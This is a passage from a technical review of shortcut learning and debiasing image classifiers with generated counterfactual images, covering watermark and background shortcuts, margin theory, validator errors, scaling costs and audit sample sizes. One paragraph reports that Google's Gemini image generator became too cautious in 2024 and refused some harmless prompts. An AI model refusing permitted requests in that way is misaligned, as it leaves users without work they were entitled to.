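UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for several shortcuts in ImageNet. They found that many of its training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. None of the validation images of cartons has one. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it often predicted "carton". Its accuracy on images of cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

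Larger models trained on more data relied on the watermark less, but it still affected every model tested. Versions of CLIP still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. The web images used to train some of these versions also include watermarked cartons, so collecting more web data had not removed the correlation.

The researchers then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images edited to vary one shortcut at a time. In the table, the first column shows the accuracy lost when every image has a watermark, and the second shows the accuracy gained on cartons. The other columns show the accuracy lost when the texture or background is misleading. All figures are in points, and smaller is better.

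| Shortcut varied in training | Watermark, all classes | Watermark, gain on cartons | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, separate last layers | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each kind of edit reduced reliance on the shortcut it varied, but the evidence that it increased reliance on the other shortcuts is much weaker than in UrbanCars. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons amounts to three images. The background figures increased by at most half a point.

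The last row is Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble. It trains one last layer on each kind of edited image and another on the unedited images. A further classifier estimates which edit a new image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. The researchers chose this design because edits can interfere with each other, as when changing an image's texture makes a watermark more conspicuous. A single last layer trained on all the edits did worse on the watermark, texture and background measures in the table. On UrbanCars, the ensemble reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points.

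Last Layer Ensemble still requires someone to name every shortcut. It addresses interference between the items on the list, but not omissions from it.

### Why covering one shortcut can hurt

Alavi explains the trade between groups with a linear model. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that each feature agrees with the label in a share *u* of the training examples, independently of the other features once the label is known. With unlimited data, logistic regression then gives the feature the weight

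log(*u* / (1 − *u*)).

An example's margin is the total weight of the features that agree with its label minus the total weight of those that disagree, and the model classifies the example correctly if the margin is positive. If generated data sets a shortcut at random, the shortcut agrees with the label half the time, so its weight is log(0.5/0.5) = 0 and it doesn't affect the margin.

Suppose a core feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples (weight 2.20), a stronger shortcut in 95% (2.94) and a weaker shortcut in 85% (1.73). The table gives the margins for examples where the core feature agrees with the label.

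| Shortcuts reversed | Neither covered | Only the weaker covered | Only the stronger covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.88 | 5.14 | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| Weaker | 3.41 | 5.14 | 0.46 | 2.20 |
| Stronger | 0.99 | −0.75 | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| Both | −2.48 | −0.75 | 0.46 | 2.20 |

Before generated data is added, the model correctly classifies examples in which only the stronger shortcut is reversed, because the core feature and the weaker shortcut together outweigh it. If the generated data covers only the weaker shortcut, that shortcut no longer helps offset the stronger one, and the margin on these examples falls from 0.99 to −0.75. The worst margin across the four groups still improves, from −2.48 to −0.75. If the generated data covers only the stronger shortcut, the model classifies all four groups correctly.

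Covering a shortcut makes the model misclassify a group it had classified correctly if the shortcut agreed with the label in that group and its weight was at least as large as the group's positive margin. The model classifies every group correctly if the core feature's weight exceeds the combined weight of the uncovered shortcuts. An incomplete list can therefore be sufficient, provided it includes the strongest shortcuts. In simulations with 100,000 examples, the fitted models' results differed from these predictions in 0.39% of the groups, all of them near ties.

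The theory assumes that every training example has been edited, but many pipelines keep the originals and add one edited copy of each. If the copy gets a random value of the stronger shortcut, that shortcut still agrees with the label in 72.5% of the enlarged set, which gives it a weight of 0.97. We calculate that the margin with both shortcuts reversed would then be 2.20 − 0.97 − 1.73 = −0.51, so covering the stronger shortcut would no longer be enough. If each copy instead gets the opposite value, as in the Waterbirds example where every image gets a copy with its background switched, the agreement is exactly 50%.

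Unequal classes also shrink the margins. If one class makes up only 20% of the data, the model starts with log-odds of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favor of the other. If only the stronger shortcut is covered, rare-class examples in which the weaker shortcut is reversed would have a margin of 0.46 − 1.39 = −0.92.

### How many false accepts the training can tolerate

If false accepts, whose labels are now wrong, make up a share δ of the training set, a core feature that agreed with the label in 90% of examples now agrees in only 0.9 − 0.8δ. Its weight falls, and the uncovered shortcuts gain influence. All groups remain right as long as δ is below

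δ* = (*p* − σ(*R*)) / (2*p* − 1),

where *p* is the core feature's original agreement, *R* is the combined weight of the uncovered shortcuts and σ is the logistic function.

If the generated data in the example covers only the stronger shortcut, the weaker one still agrees with the label in 85% of cases. The tolerance for validator errors is then (0.90 − 0.85)/0.80 = 6.25%, the rate at which the core feature is no more reliable than the weaker shortcut. If the data covers both shortcuts, the tolerance is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.80 = 50%. Leaving a shortcut off the list therefore also makes the pipeline more sensitive to validator errors.

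The formula doesn't apply when the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts always agree with the label in training. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that such perfect correlations can still be spurious. When they are present, a model that fits every training example can fail after a single false accept. Suppose that every waterbird has a watermark, no landbird does, and the generated data covers only the background. A false accept might be a landbird with a watermark and the label "waterbird". Apart from its background, it could be identical to a genuine landbird with a watermark, so a model that ignores backgrounds can't fit the false label and also classify the genuine landbird correctly.

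In one of Alavi's simulations, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced the worst group's accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. With a moderate penalty on large weights, the model could tolerate up to five false accepts. A real training example with the uncovered shortcut reversed also prevents the core feature from losing all its weight, so it is worth keeping even a few real minority examples.

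### Tests on photographs

To test the theory on real birds, Alavi built a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts. The background agrees with the class in 95% of the training images, and a watermark reading "© PHOTOSTOCK" agrees in 90%. A program assembles each image from its parts, so all edits are exact. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs. Every test bird appears in all four groups.

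| Covered by the edits | Neither reversed | Background reversed | Watermark reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Covering one shortcut lowered accuracy on images where only the other was reversed, by 3.8 points when the background was covered and by 5.7 points when the watermark was. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% or 85.8% with one shortcut covered, depending on which, and to 98.2% with both covered. CLIP models showed the same pattern.

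These results make an incomplete list look fairly harmless, because the bird itself is a strong cue and covering the background accounts for most of the improvement. Omissions did more harm in a second experiment, in which Alavi added four artificial shortcuts to small pictures of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. A network trained from scratch reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test images but 0.0% on the worst group. With one, two, three and four shortcuts covered, average worst-group accuracy was 0.1%, 0.7%, 6.3% and 70.9%. Each shortcut alone outweighed the core feature, so a list with one omission was almost useless.

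Covering some shortcuts also didn't teach the network to ignore the others. When four of the eight shortcuts in the images were covered, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only uncovered shortcuts were reversed. But Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on varied misleading images helped with correlations that weren't in the training data. They started with large pretrained models and used many kinds of images, whereas Alavi trained a small network on the same few artificial cues throughout.

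To measure the effect of false accepts, Alavi replaced the bird in some of the edited training images with one of the other class and kept the old label. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts.

| Share of false accepts | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 63.4% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 45.7% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 78.9% |
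| 30% | 2.0% | 78.9% |

With only the background covered, 5% false accepts caused a 30-point drop. The model had largely stopped relying on the bird. When Alavi replaced the bird in test images but kept the old background and watermark, the model classified only 18% of them by the new bird, down from 90%.

The 78.9% at the bottom of the last column is misleadingly high. At that point the model calls every bird a landbird, but every group in this test contains both classes, so the model still gets the landbirds in each group right. If the groups were defined by label and background, as in the original Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy would be zero.

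### Where the theory failed

The theory predicted the direction of the changes on photographs better than their size. Inserting the measured strengths of the bird, background and watermark into the formula gives a positive margin for every group, so no picture should have been misclassified. Some were, because the bird in them was harder to recognize. The theory misses these errors because it treats all pictures in a group alike.

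Alavi's predictions about false accepts were also too optimistic. Before the experiment, Alavi predicted a tolerance of 10% with the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered, but the model failed at 5% and 20%. Alavi had assumed that the classes were equally common, when only 21% of the birds were waterbirds. Correcting for this gives tolerances of 3% and 21%, which fit the results well. Alavi made the correction only after seeing the failure, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

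With the cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually as false accepts increased, without the sharp threshold that the theory predicts. On the birds, Alavi added a training term that pushes the model to give the same answer before and after an edit, which made false accepts more harmful. When both shortcuts were covered and there were 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the term and 96.9% without it. If an edit has changed the bird, the term trains the model to ignore that change too.

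The assumption that the effects of different shortcuts add up worked well for the cats and dogs, where each shortcut was a separate visual detail. It may not hold when one part of the input belongs to several shortcuts. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in transformers, raises this possibility for individual words and image regions. It also suggests that adding a weak shortcut can reduce reliance on a strong one, but leaves open how shortcuts interact.

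### Listing a feature that carries real information

The opposite error is to cover a feature the model should use. In the linear example, a model that uses all three features classifies 97.4% of examples correctly as long as the training correlations hold. Covering both shortcuts reduces this to 90%, the accuracy of the core feature alone. As with the colored digits, this loss is worthwhile only if the correlations are likely to change.

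Accuracy falls on examples where the core feature is misleading or unclear, because the model had relied on the other features to get them right. In Alavi's cats and dogs experiment, for example, covering all four shortcuts reduced accuracy on ordinary test images from 99.2% to 73.0%. The theory predicted no change in groups whose reversed shortcuts were already covered, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average, mostly when the last shortcut was covered. Some of the small pictures were hard to recognize without the artificial cues.

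Alavi cites Khani and Liang (2021), who showed in *Removing Spurious Features Can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature in regression can lower accuracy, and can lower it more for some groups than others. Removing a feature can therefore do harm even when it has been correctly identified as spurious.

If the specification confuses the core feature with the shortcut, better training makes the model worse. On pictures where bird and habitat disagree, a model that is right 95% of the time if the bird is the core feature is right only 5% of the time if the habitat is. A high score on such pictures therefore can't show that the specification is right.

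A well-known case outside classification is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 generated pictures of people with historically implausible ethnicities. Google paused the feature and published an account by Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president. He wrote that Google had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

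Google was tuning a generator, and its account doesn't describe this as training on counterfactual examples, but the specification error is similar. The generator can vary ethnicity for a prompt such as "a football player", but when a prompt is about a particular historical group, ethnicity can be part of what the user asked for. The rule "vary ethnicity" alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

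### Penalties instead of a list of biases

A developer who can't list the shortcuts might instead list the features known to matter and penalize the model for using anything else. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyzes such penalties. It divides the inputs to a linear model into known concepts, such as the presence of a beak in a bird picture, unknown concepts that also affect the outcome, and shortcuts. The unknown concepts and shortcuts come mixed together from a pretrained network, so the developer can't tell them apart.

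The difficulty is greatest when a shortcut and an unknown concept always have the same value in training. If the outcome equals the unknown concept, a model can fit the training data using only the concept, only the shortcut, or any mixture of the two whose weights add up to 1.

- An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights. It is 1 for every mixture with no negative weights, so it gives no reason to prefer the real cause. Methods that use this penalty tend to keep few features, and they may keep only the shortcut.
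- An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights. It is lowest when each feature has a weight of 0.5, so the shortcut keeps half of the influence and the real cause loses half.

If the shortcut reversed its sign in new data, the model with two weights of 0.5 would predict 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, instead of the correct value of 1, whenever the unknown concept is 1.

Hong and colleagues prove more generally that L2 penalties and two variants shrink the weights of shortcuts. The variants adjust each feature's penalty according to its estimated causal role, so wrong estimates can lead the model to rely on shortcuts. The researchers also show that L1 and a related penalty, EYE, don't guarantee a reduction and can increase reliance on a shortcut. The L2 penalties suppress unlisted concepts along with the shortcuts, much as incomplete edits removed the weight of unlisted core features in Joshi and He's analysis.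 The model is linear, and perfect correlation is an extreme case, but the comparison shows that a penalty can't replace knowledge of which features matter. Generated data could separate the two features if someone knew to vary one without the other.

### How to recognize a faulty specification

Testing one feature at a time can miss a bias that was left off the list. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, changing one shortcut rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still pointed to the same answer. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring the change in the network's score revealed all eight.

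Combinations of shortcuts matter for the same reason. In one of Alavi's simulations, a model was usually right when only one of two shortcuts was reversed but wrong on every example with both reversed. Alavi also derives an upper limit on a model's error that includes an audit of the validator. The limit applies only to the listed edits, used one at a time, so it doesn't cover omitted shortcuts or these combinations.

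A feature can also be on the list but described too broadly. Li and colleagues tested reliance on texture in two ways, using photographs with replaced textures and artistic renditions of objects. A network trained only on ImageNet lost 62.6 points of accuracy on the altered photographs and 50.4 on the renditions. When a network of the same design was pretrained on 3.6 billion images and only its last layer was retrained, it lost just 19.8 points on the renditions but 67.3 on the altered photographs. Anyone who used only one of these tests would reach the wrong conclusion about "texture" as a whole.

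A specification can name the right feature and still change a model's scores in the wrong direction, as with the reward models that learned to penalize features they hadn't overvalued. A model that overcorrects in this way would score well on a test where the feature appears only in bad examples.

| Error in the specification | Example | Symptom | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut is missing | The list names the background but not the object beside the car | Accuracy rises when the listed cue is reversed and falls when another one is | Measure accuracy for every combination of reversed cues; edit unlisted features and compare the change in score with that from an irrelevant edit |
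| An informative feature is included | The habitat of an animal that is hard to see | Accuracy falls on ordinary data, especially where the core feature is unclear | Ask people to label examples with and without the feature; compare models trained with and without the edits on real data from new places |
| A feature is too coarse | "Texture" or "ethnicity" without further conditions | Two tests of the same feature disagree, or a rule works for some prompts and fails for others | Report results separately for finer values and contexts |
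| The correction has the wrong direction | Every generated answer with a list is the rejected one | The model avoids the feature more than people do | Measure the model's preference before training; test good and bad examples both with and without the feature |

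## What changes when such pipelines are run at scale

### The number of combinations

Each two-valued feature added to a bias specification doubles the number of groups. Waterbirds has four groups and UrbanCars has eight. Ten such features and two classes give 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 groups. In 2025, Yang and colleagues paid 8 cents for each of the 3,880 images they used to verify spurious correlations. The table shows the cost of 100 images per group at that price.

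| Two-valued features | Groups (two classes) | Images | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 400 | $32 |
| 5 | 64 | 6,400 | $512 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 204,800 | $16,384 |
| 20 | 2,097,152 | 209,715,200 | $16.8 million |

A cheaper generator only postpones the problem, since 20 features would still cost $2.1 million at 1 cent per image. Filtering also raises the price of each accepted image. Yazdan Parast and colleagues' filter discarded 38% of their edited Waterbirds images, which would raise the price from 8 cents to 13. A filter that rejects 85%, like the one Wu and colleagues used for sentence pairs, would raise it to 53 cents.

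A developer can make the listed features uninformative without filling every group. For each image, a program can choose each feature's value by coin toss, independently of the class. With 10,000 images ($800) split evenly between two classes, each value appears about 2,500 times with each class, whether the list has 10 features or 20. By chance, a feature will typically be about 1 percentage point more common in one class than in the other, and the largest of 20 differences will be about 2 points. In the original Waterbirds training set, the difference for water backgrounds is 90 points.

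This leaves most combinations untested. With 20 features, 10,000 images can cover less than 0.5% of the groups. A model might fail on small birds photographed at night behind a fence, and the data might not include any. Pairs of features are easier to test, because each combination of two feature values and a class has about 1,250 images. At 90% accuracy, the sampling error is then less than 1 point. But 20 features form 190 pairs and therefore 1,520 groups, and the worst group could easily be 3 sampling errors below average by chance. A developer should therefore confirm any apparent failure on new images.

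The coin toss also controls only the prompt, which the generator may not follow exactly. If a generator gets each feature right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 36% of its images will have all 20 features right. These errors do little harm if they are equally common in both classes. But if the generator adds water mainly to pictures of waterbirds, the correlation returns even though the prompts were balanced.

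### Whether more generated images keep helping

Once the listed features no longer predict the label, more images can help only by adding variety. The benefit was small in the debiasing experiments that varied the number of images. Yazdan Parast and colleagues added between 3,000 and 6,000 edited pictures of blond men and non-blond women to CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 85.6% with the fewest added images, 86.7% with the most, and between 85.6% and 87.1% at the four sizes in between. Their main CelebA result varied by about 1.4 points between runs, so these numbers show no clear trend. Basu and colleagues' results also changed little between 5,000 and 20,000 generated images.

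Studies of ordinary image recognition cover a much wider range. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, trained classifiers entirely on generated images of the ImageNet classes and tested them on real ones. Between 125,000 and 4 million images, the test loss *L* followed a power law in the number of images *D*:

*L* ∝ *D*⁻ᵏ.

If *k* were 0.1, each doubling of the data would reduce the loss by about 7%. Generated images had a smaller *k* than real ones, so they fell further behind as the dataset grew. The curve flattened beyond about 4 million images. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the classifier, since a larger one extended the trend to about 8 million.

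They also trained CLIP models on captions paired with real images, generated images or both. The table gives the average accuracy on 15 recognition datasets.

| Captions | Generated images | Real images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| 8 million | 27.4% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| 128 million | 42.9% | 62.3% | 63.4% |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

Adding generated images to real ones improved results by 6.6 points with 1 million captions but by only 0.4 points with 371 million. The combined set has two images per caption, so part of the larger gain may come from having more images. Training on 371 million generated images alone gave slightly worse results than training on 16 million real ones (49.8%).

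Generated images compared better with real ones when the test images differed greatly from the training data. On sketches and artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes, classifiers trained on large generated sets sometimes outperformed those trained on the real photographs. These tests are closer to the purpose of debiasing, although a sketch tests for different shortcuts than a photograph of a waterbird in a forest does.

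Adding more generated images can make a classifier worse. *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which a classifier did worse than one trained on real images alone once the generated images exceeded 4.8 million, four times the size of ImageNet. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning, which had made the generator imitate its training images too closely, and reports no such decline with its own more varied images. Debiasing pipelines may face a greater risk, since many fine-tune a generator on far fewer images, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. Nagano and colleagues add that traces of the generation process can prevent accuracy from rising with the amount of data.

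In *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026), by contrast, accuracy on a multimodal reasoning task rose from 43.9% to 46.1% as the number of generated training examples grew from 50 to 1,400. The gain was about half a point per doubling, with no sign of levelling off. The range is too small to show what would happen with millions of images.

### Real images as an alternative

A generator learns from real images, so a developer could search those images for training examples instead of generating new ones. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) adapted a CLIP model to five recognition tasks using either images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 or images retrieved from the public collection of 2 billion captioned images it was trained on. The retrieved images worked at least as well on every task.

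The largest difference between generated and retrieved images was in recognizing types of aircraft. The original model scored 64.9% with a last layer fitted on real labelled images. Adapting it first with 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy. On a dataset of textures, accuracy rose until 110,000 generated images were used, then declined as more were added.

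To find out why, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved images and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which kept the content but introduced traces of the generator. Even light treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft. Heavily treated images were still better than fully generated ones, so the traces explain only part of the gap. The generated aircraft also had wrong details, although a CLIP filter had kept only the best 30% of the images. An Airbus A320, for example, had the wrong number of engines, which changes a core feature but leaves the picture looking like an aircraft.

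Retrieval doesn't remove spurious correlations, however. A search for "waterbird" returns mostly birds near water, because that is what people photograph. A query can include a different background, but it won't return combinations that the collection lacks. Geng and colleagues suggest using generators for these missing combinations, which fits the large gains on MetaShift and the small ones on Waterbirds. They didn't test robustness to shortcuts, so a direct comparison of retrieval and generation for debiasing would still be valuable.

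### Newer generators can make worse training data

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested whether these problems disappear as image generators improve, using 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each generator produced 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes from prompts containing only the class name. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's images and tested it on real photographs and on new images from the same generator. Training on real images gave 73.0% accuracy on the photographs.

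| Generator | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest generator gave the best training data and the newest gave the worst, though the decline wasn't steady. The newer models follow prompts more closely and often place the object in the center of a plain or blurred background. Their pictures cover less of the variety found in real photographs. When Cohen and colleagues searched for missing variety, they also ranked the newest of their four generators as the most biased.

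Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training image and used the descriptions as prompts. These detailed prompts helped the newer generators considerably. For the generators that benefited most, making one image from each of 500 descriptions worked better than making five from each of 100. A developer using a recent generator should therefore probably add more varied prompts before generating more images per prompt.

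Captions of real images also carry over the correlations in those images. A caption for a photograph of a waterbird will usually mention the lake, and the generator will draw it. A debiasing pipeline would have to change the background in each caption while keeping the other details. Even then, the generated images would lack realistic fine texture, which detailed prompts barely improved.

These experiments trained only on generated images, whereas most debiasing pipelines also use real ones. *Scientific Image Synthesis* found that a stronger generator produced slightly better training data than Qwen-Image (58.1% against 57.1%), so the decline may not apply to every task or to proprietary models.

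### Shared blind spots

The last column of the table shows why a test set should come from a different source than the training set. A classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures appears almost perfect on other Qwen-Image pictures and fails on nine out of ten real photographs. Luo and colleagues use one generator and one set of clusters to produce both the added training images and the images for refitting the last layer, so if a cluster mixes two groups that matter, neither group of images will separate them.

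Using several generators helps only if they have different weaknesses. Many generators use an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX, then trained classifiers on the results. For classifiers that saw only fine detail, accuracy on real images fell from 51.6% to between 37.1% and 37.7%, depending on the autoencoder. Switching between the three would therefore not have solved the problem.

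Shared captioners and judges can cause the same problem. Suppose ten teams look for biases, and each has a 10% chance of overlooking watermarks. If the teams work independently, the chance that all ten overlook them is one in 10 billion. If they all use the same captioner, and there is a 10% chance that it omits watermarks from every caption, the chance is one in ten. Agreement between the teams' lists would then be weak evidence that the lists are complete.

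Yang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o alone in the early steps may limit which correlations their pipeline can find. Later checks by people and other models can remove false suggestions but can't add correlations that GPT-4o missed.

A test built from the same list of biases as the training data will also miss a bias that the list omits. Suppose a generator draws 60% of waterbirds and 20% of landbirds in flight, regardless of the background. A classifier that looks only at whether the bird is flying would be right for 60% of the waterbirds and 80% of the landbirds. Its accuracy for each class would be the same on land and on water, so a test for reliance on the background would find no gap, even though the classifier used flight as a shortcut for every bird.

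If the list of biases wrongly includes useful evidence, the mistake is just as hard to notice, because a model that ignores that evidence scores well on a test built from the same list. When many developers reuse the list, all their models can have this flaw and still pass the test.

### Feedback from one generation of models to the next

Generated images can end up in the training data of later generators. If each generator makes rare features a little rarer, the losses accumulate. In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) divided the real images of each class into those that are the nearest neighbor of at least one other image, which are more typical, and those that are not. Generated images resembled the first group more closely than the second, a tendency that could start such a process.

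A simple calculation shows how this could develop. Suppose that a feature appears in 5% of real images and that every generator reproduces it at 80% of its frequency in the training data. If a share *r* of each new training set is real and the previous generator's output has the feature with frequency *gₜ*, the next generator's frequency is

*gₜ₊₁* = 0.8 [*r* × 5% + (1 − *r*) *gₜ*].

The first generator learns only from real images, so it starts at 4%.

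| Real share of later training sets | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Under these assumptions, mixing in real data stops the decline but doesn't restore the original frequency. The constant factor of 80% is a simplification, and Liu and colleagues measured a single generation, so their results don't show how quickly real generators would lose variety.

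A program can preserve the features listed in a bias specification by generating examples until each feature reaches a fixed quota. Unlisted features have no quota, so over several generations a dataset could stay perfectly balanced on the listed features while losing other variation. Adding real data would slow that loss but also bring back the original spurious correlations, so the developer would have to rebalance the listed features each time.

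Selecting images for variety is another possible remedy. Liu and colleagues choose generated images that are close to real ones but away from the typical examples. They report matching the performance of real data with up to 40% fewer generated images. The method needs real reference images and defines variety in terms of them, so it can't recover anything that the real dataset also lacks.

### How many examples people need to check

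People can check a sample of the generated data without relying on the same models. The sample size they need depends on the error rate they want to rule out and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. By the earlier audit formula, they can rule out an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence if they check 59 random examples and find no errors. If the sample contains errors, people need a larger one to reach the same conclusion.

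| Errors found | Sample needed to rule out 5% | Sample needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

Auditors should choose a row before they start. If they keep extending the sample until the result looks good, the 95% confidence no longer holds. With the smallest sample, they are also likely to reject acceptable data. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 examples is only 30%. With 208 examples and up to five errors allowed, the data would pass about three times in four.

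A 5% limit on false accepts may be too loose when the specification omits a strong shortcut, since Alavi's two-shortcut Waterbirds model failed at that rate when the specification covered only the background. Auditors also miss errors, and if they catch only 80% of them, they need 74 clean examples instead of 59 to rule out a true rate of 5%.

Applying the 5% limit separately to each of four groups takes 236 checks, or 344 if all four limits must hold at once with 95% confidence. At 30 seconds per check and $20 an hour, 344 checks would cost about $57. Running 59 checks on each of the 2,048 groups in the first table would take about 1,000 hours and cost around $20,000, more than the images themselves. A developer with that many groups could check the rarest ones separately and sample the rest together. Specialist material, such as edited chest X-rays, would cost far more to check because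 few people can judge it in 30 seconds.

Auditors who only answer questions from the bias specification will miss any bias it omits. Some of them should therefore describe the images without seeing the specification, so that the developer can compare the descriptions between classes. If 30% of the generated waterbirds and 20% of the landbirds were in flight, about 290 descriptions from each class would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is several times the 59 checks needed for an error limit, but the comparison can reveal a correlation that nobody thought to ask about.
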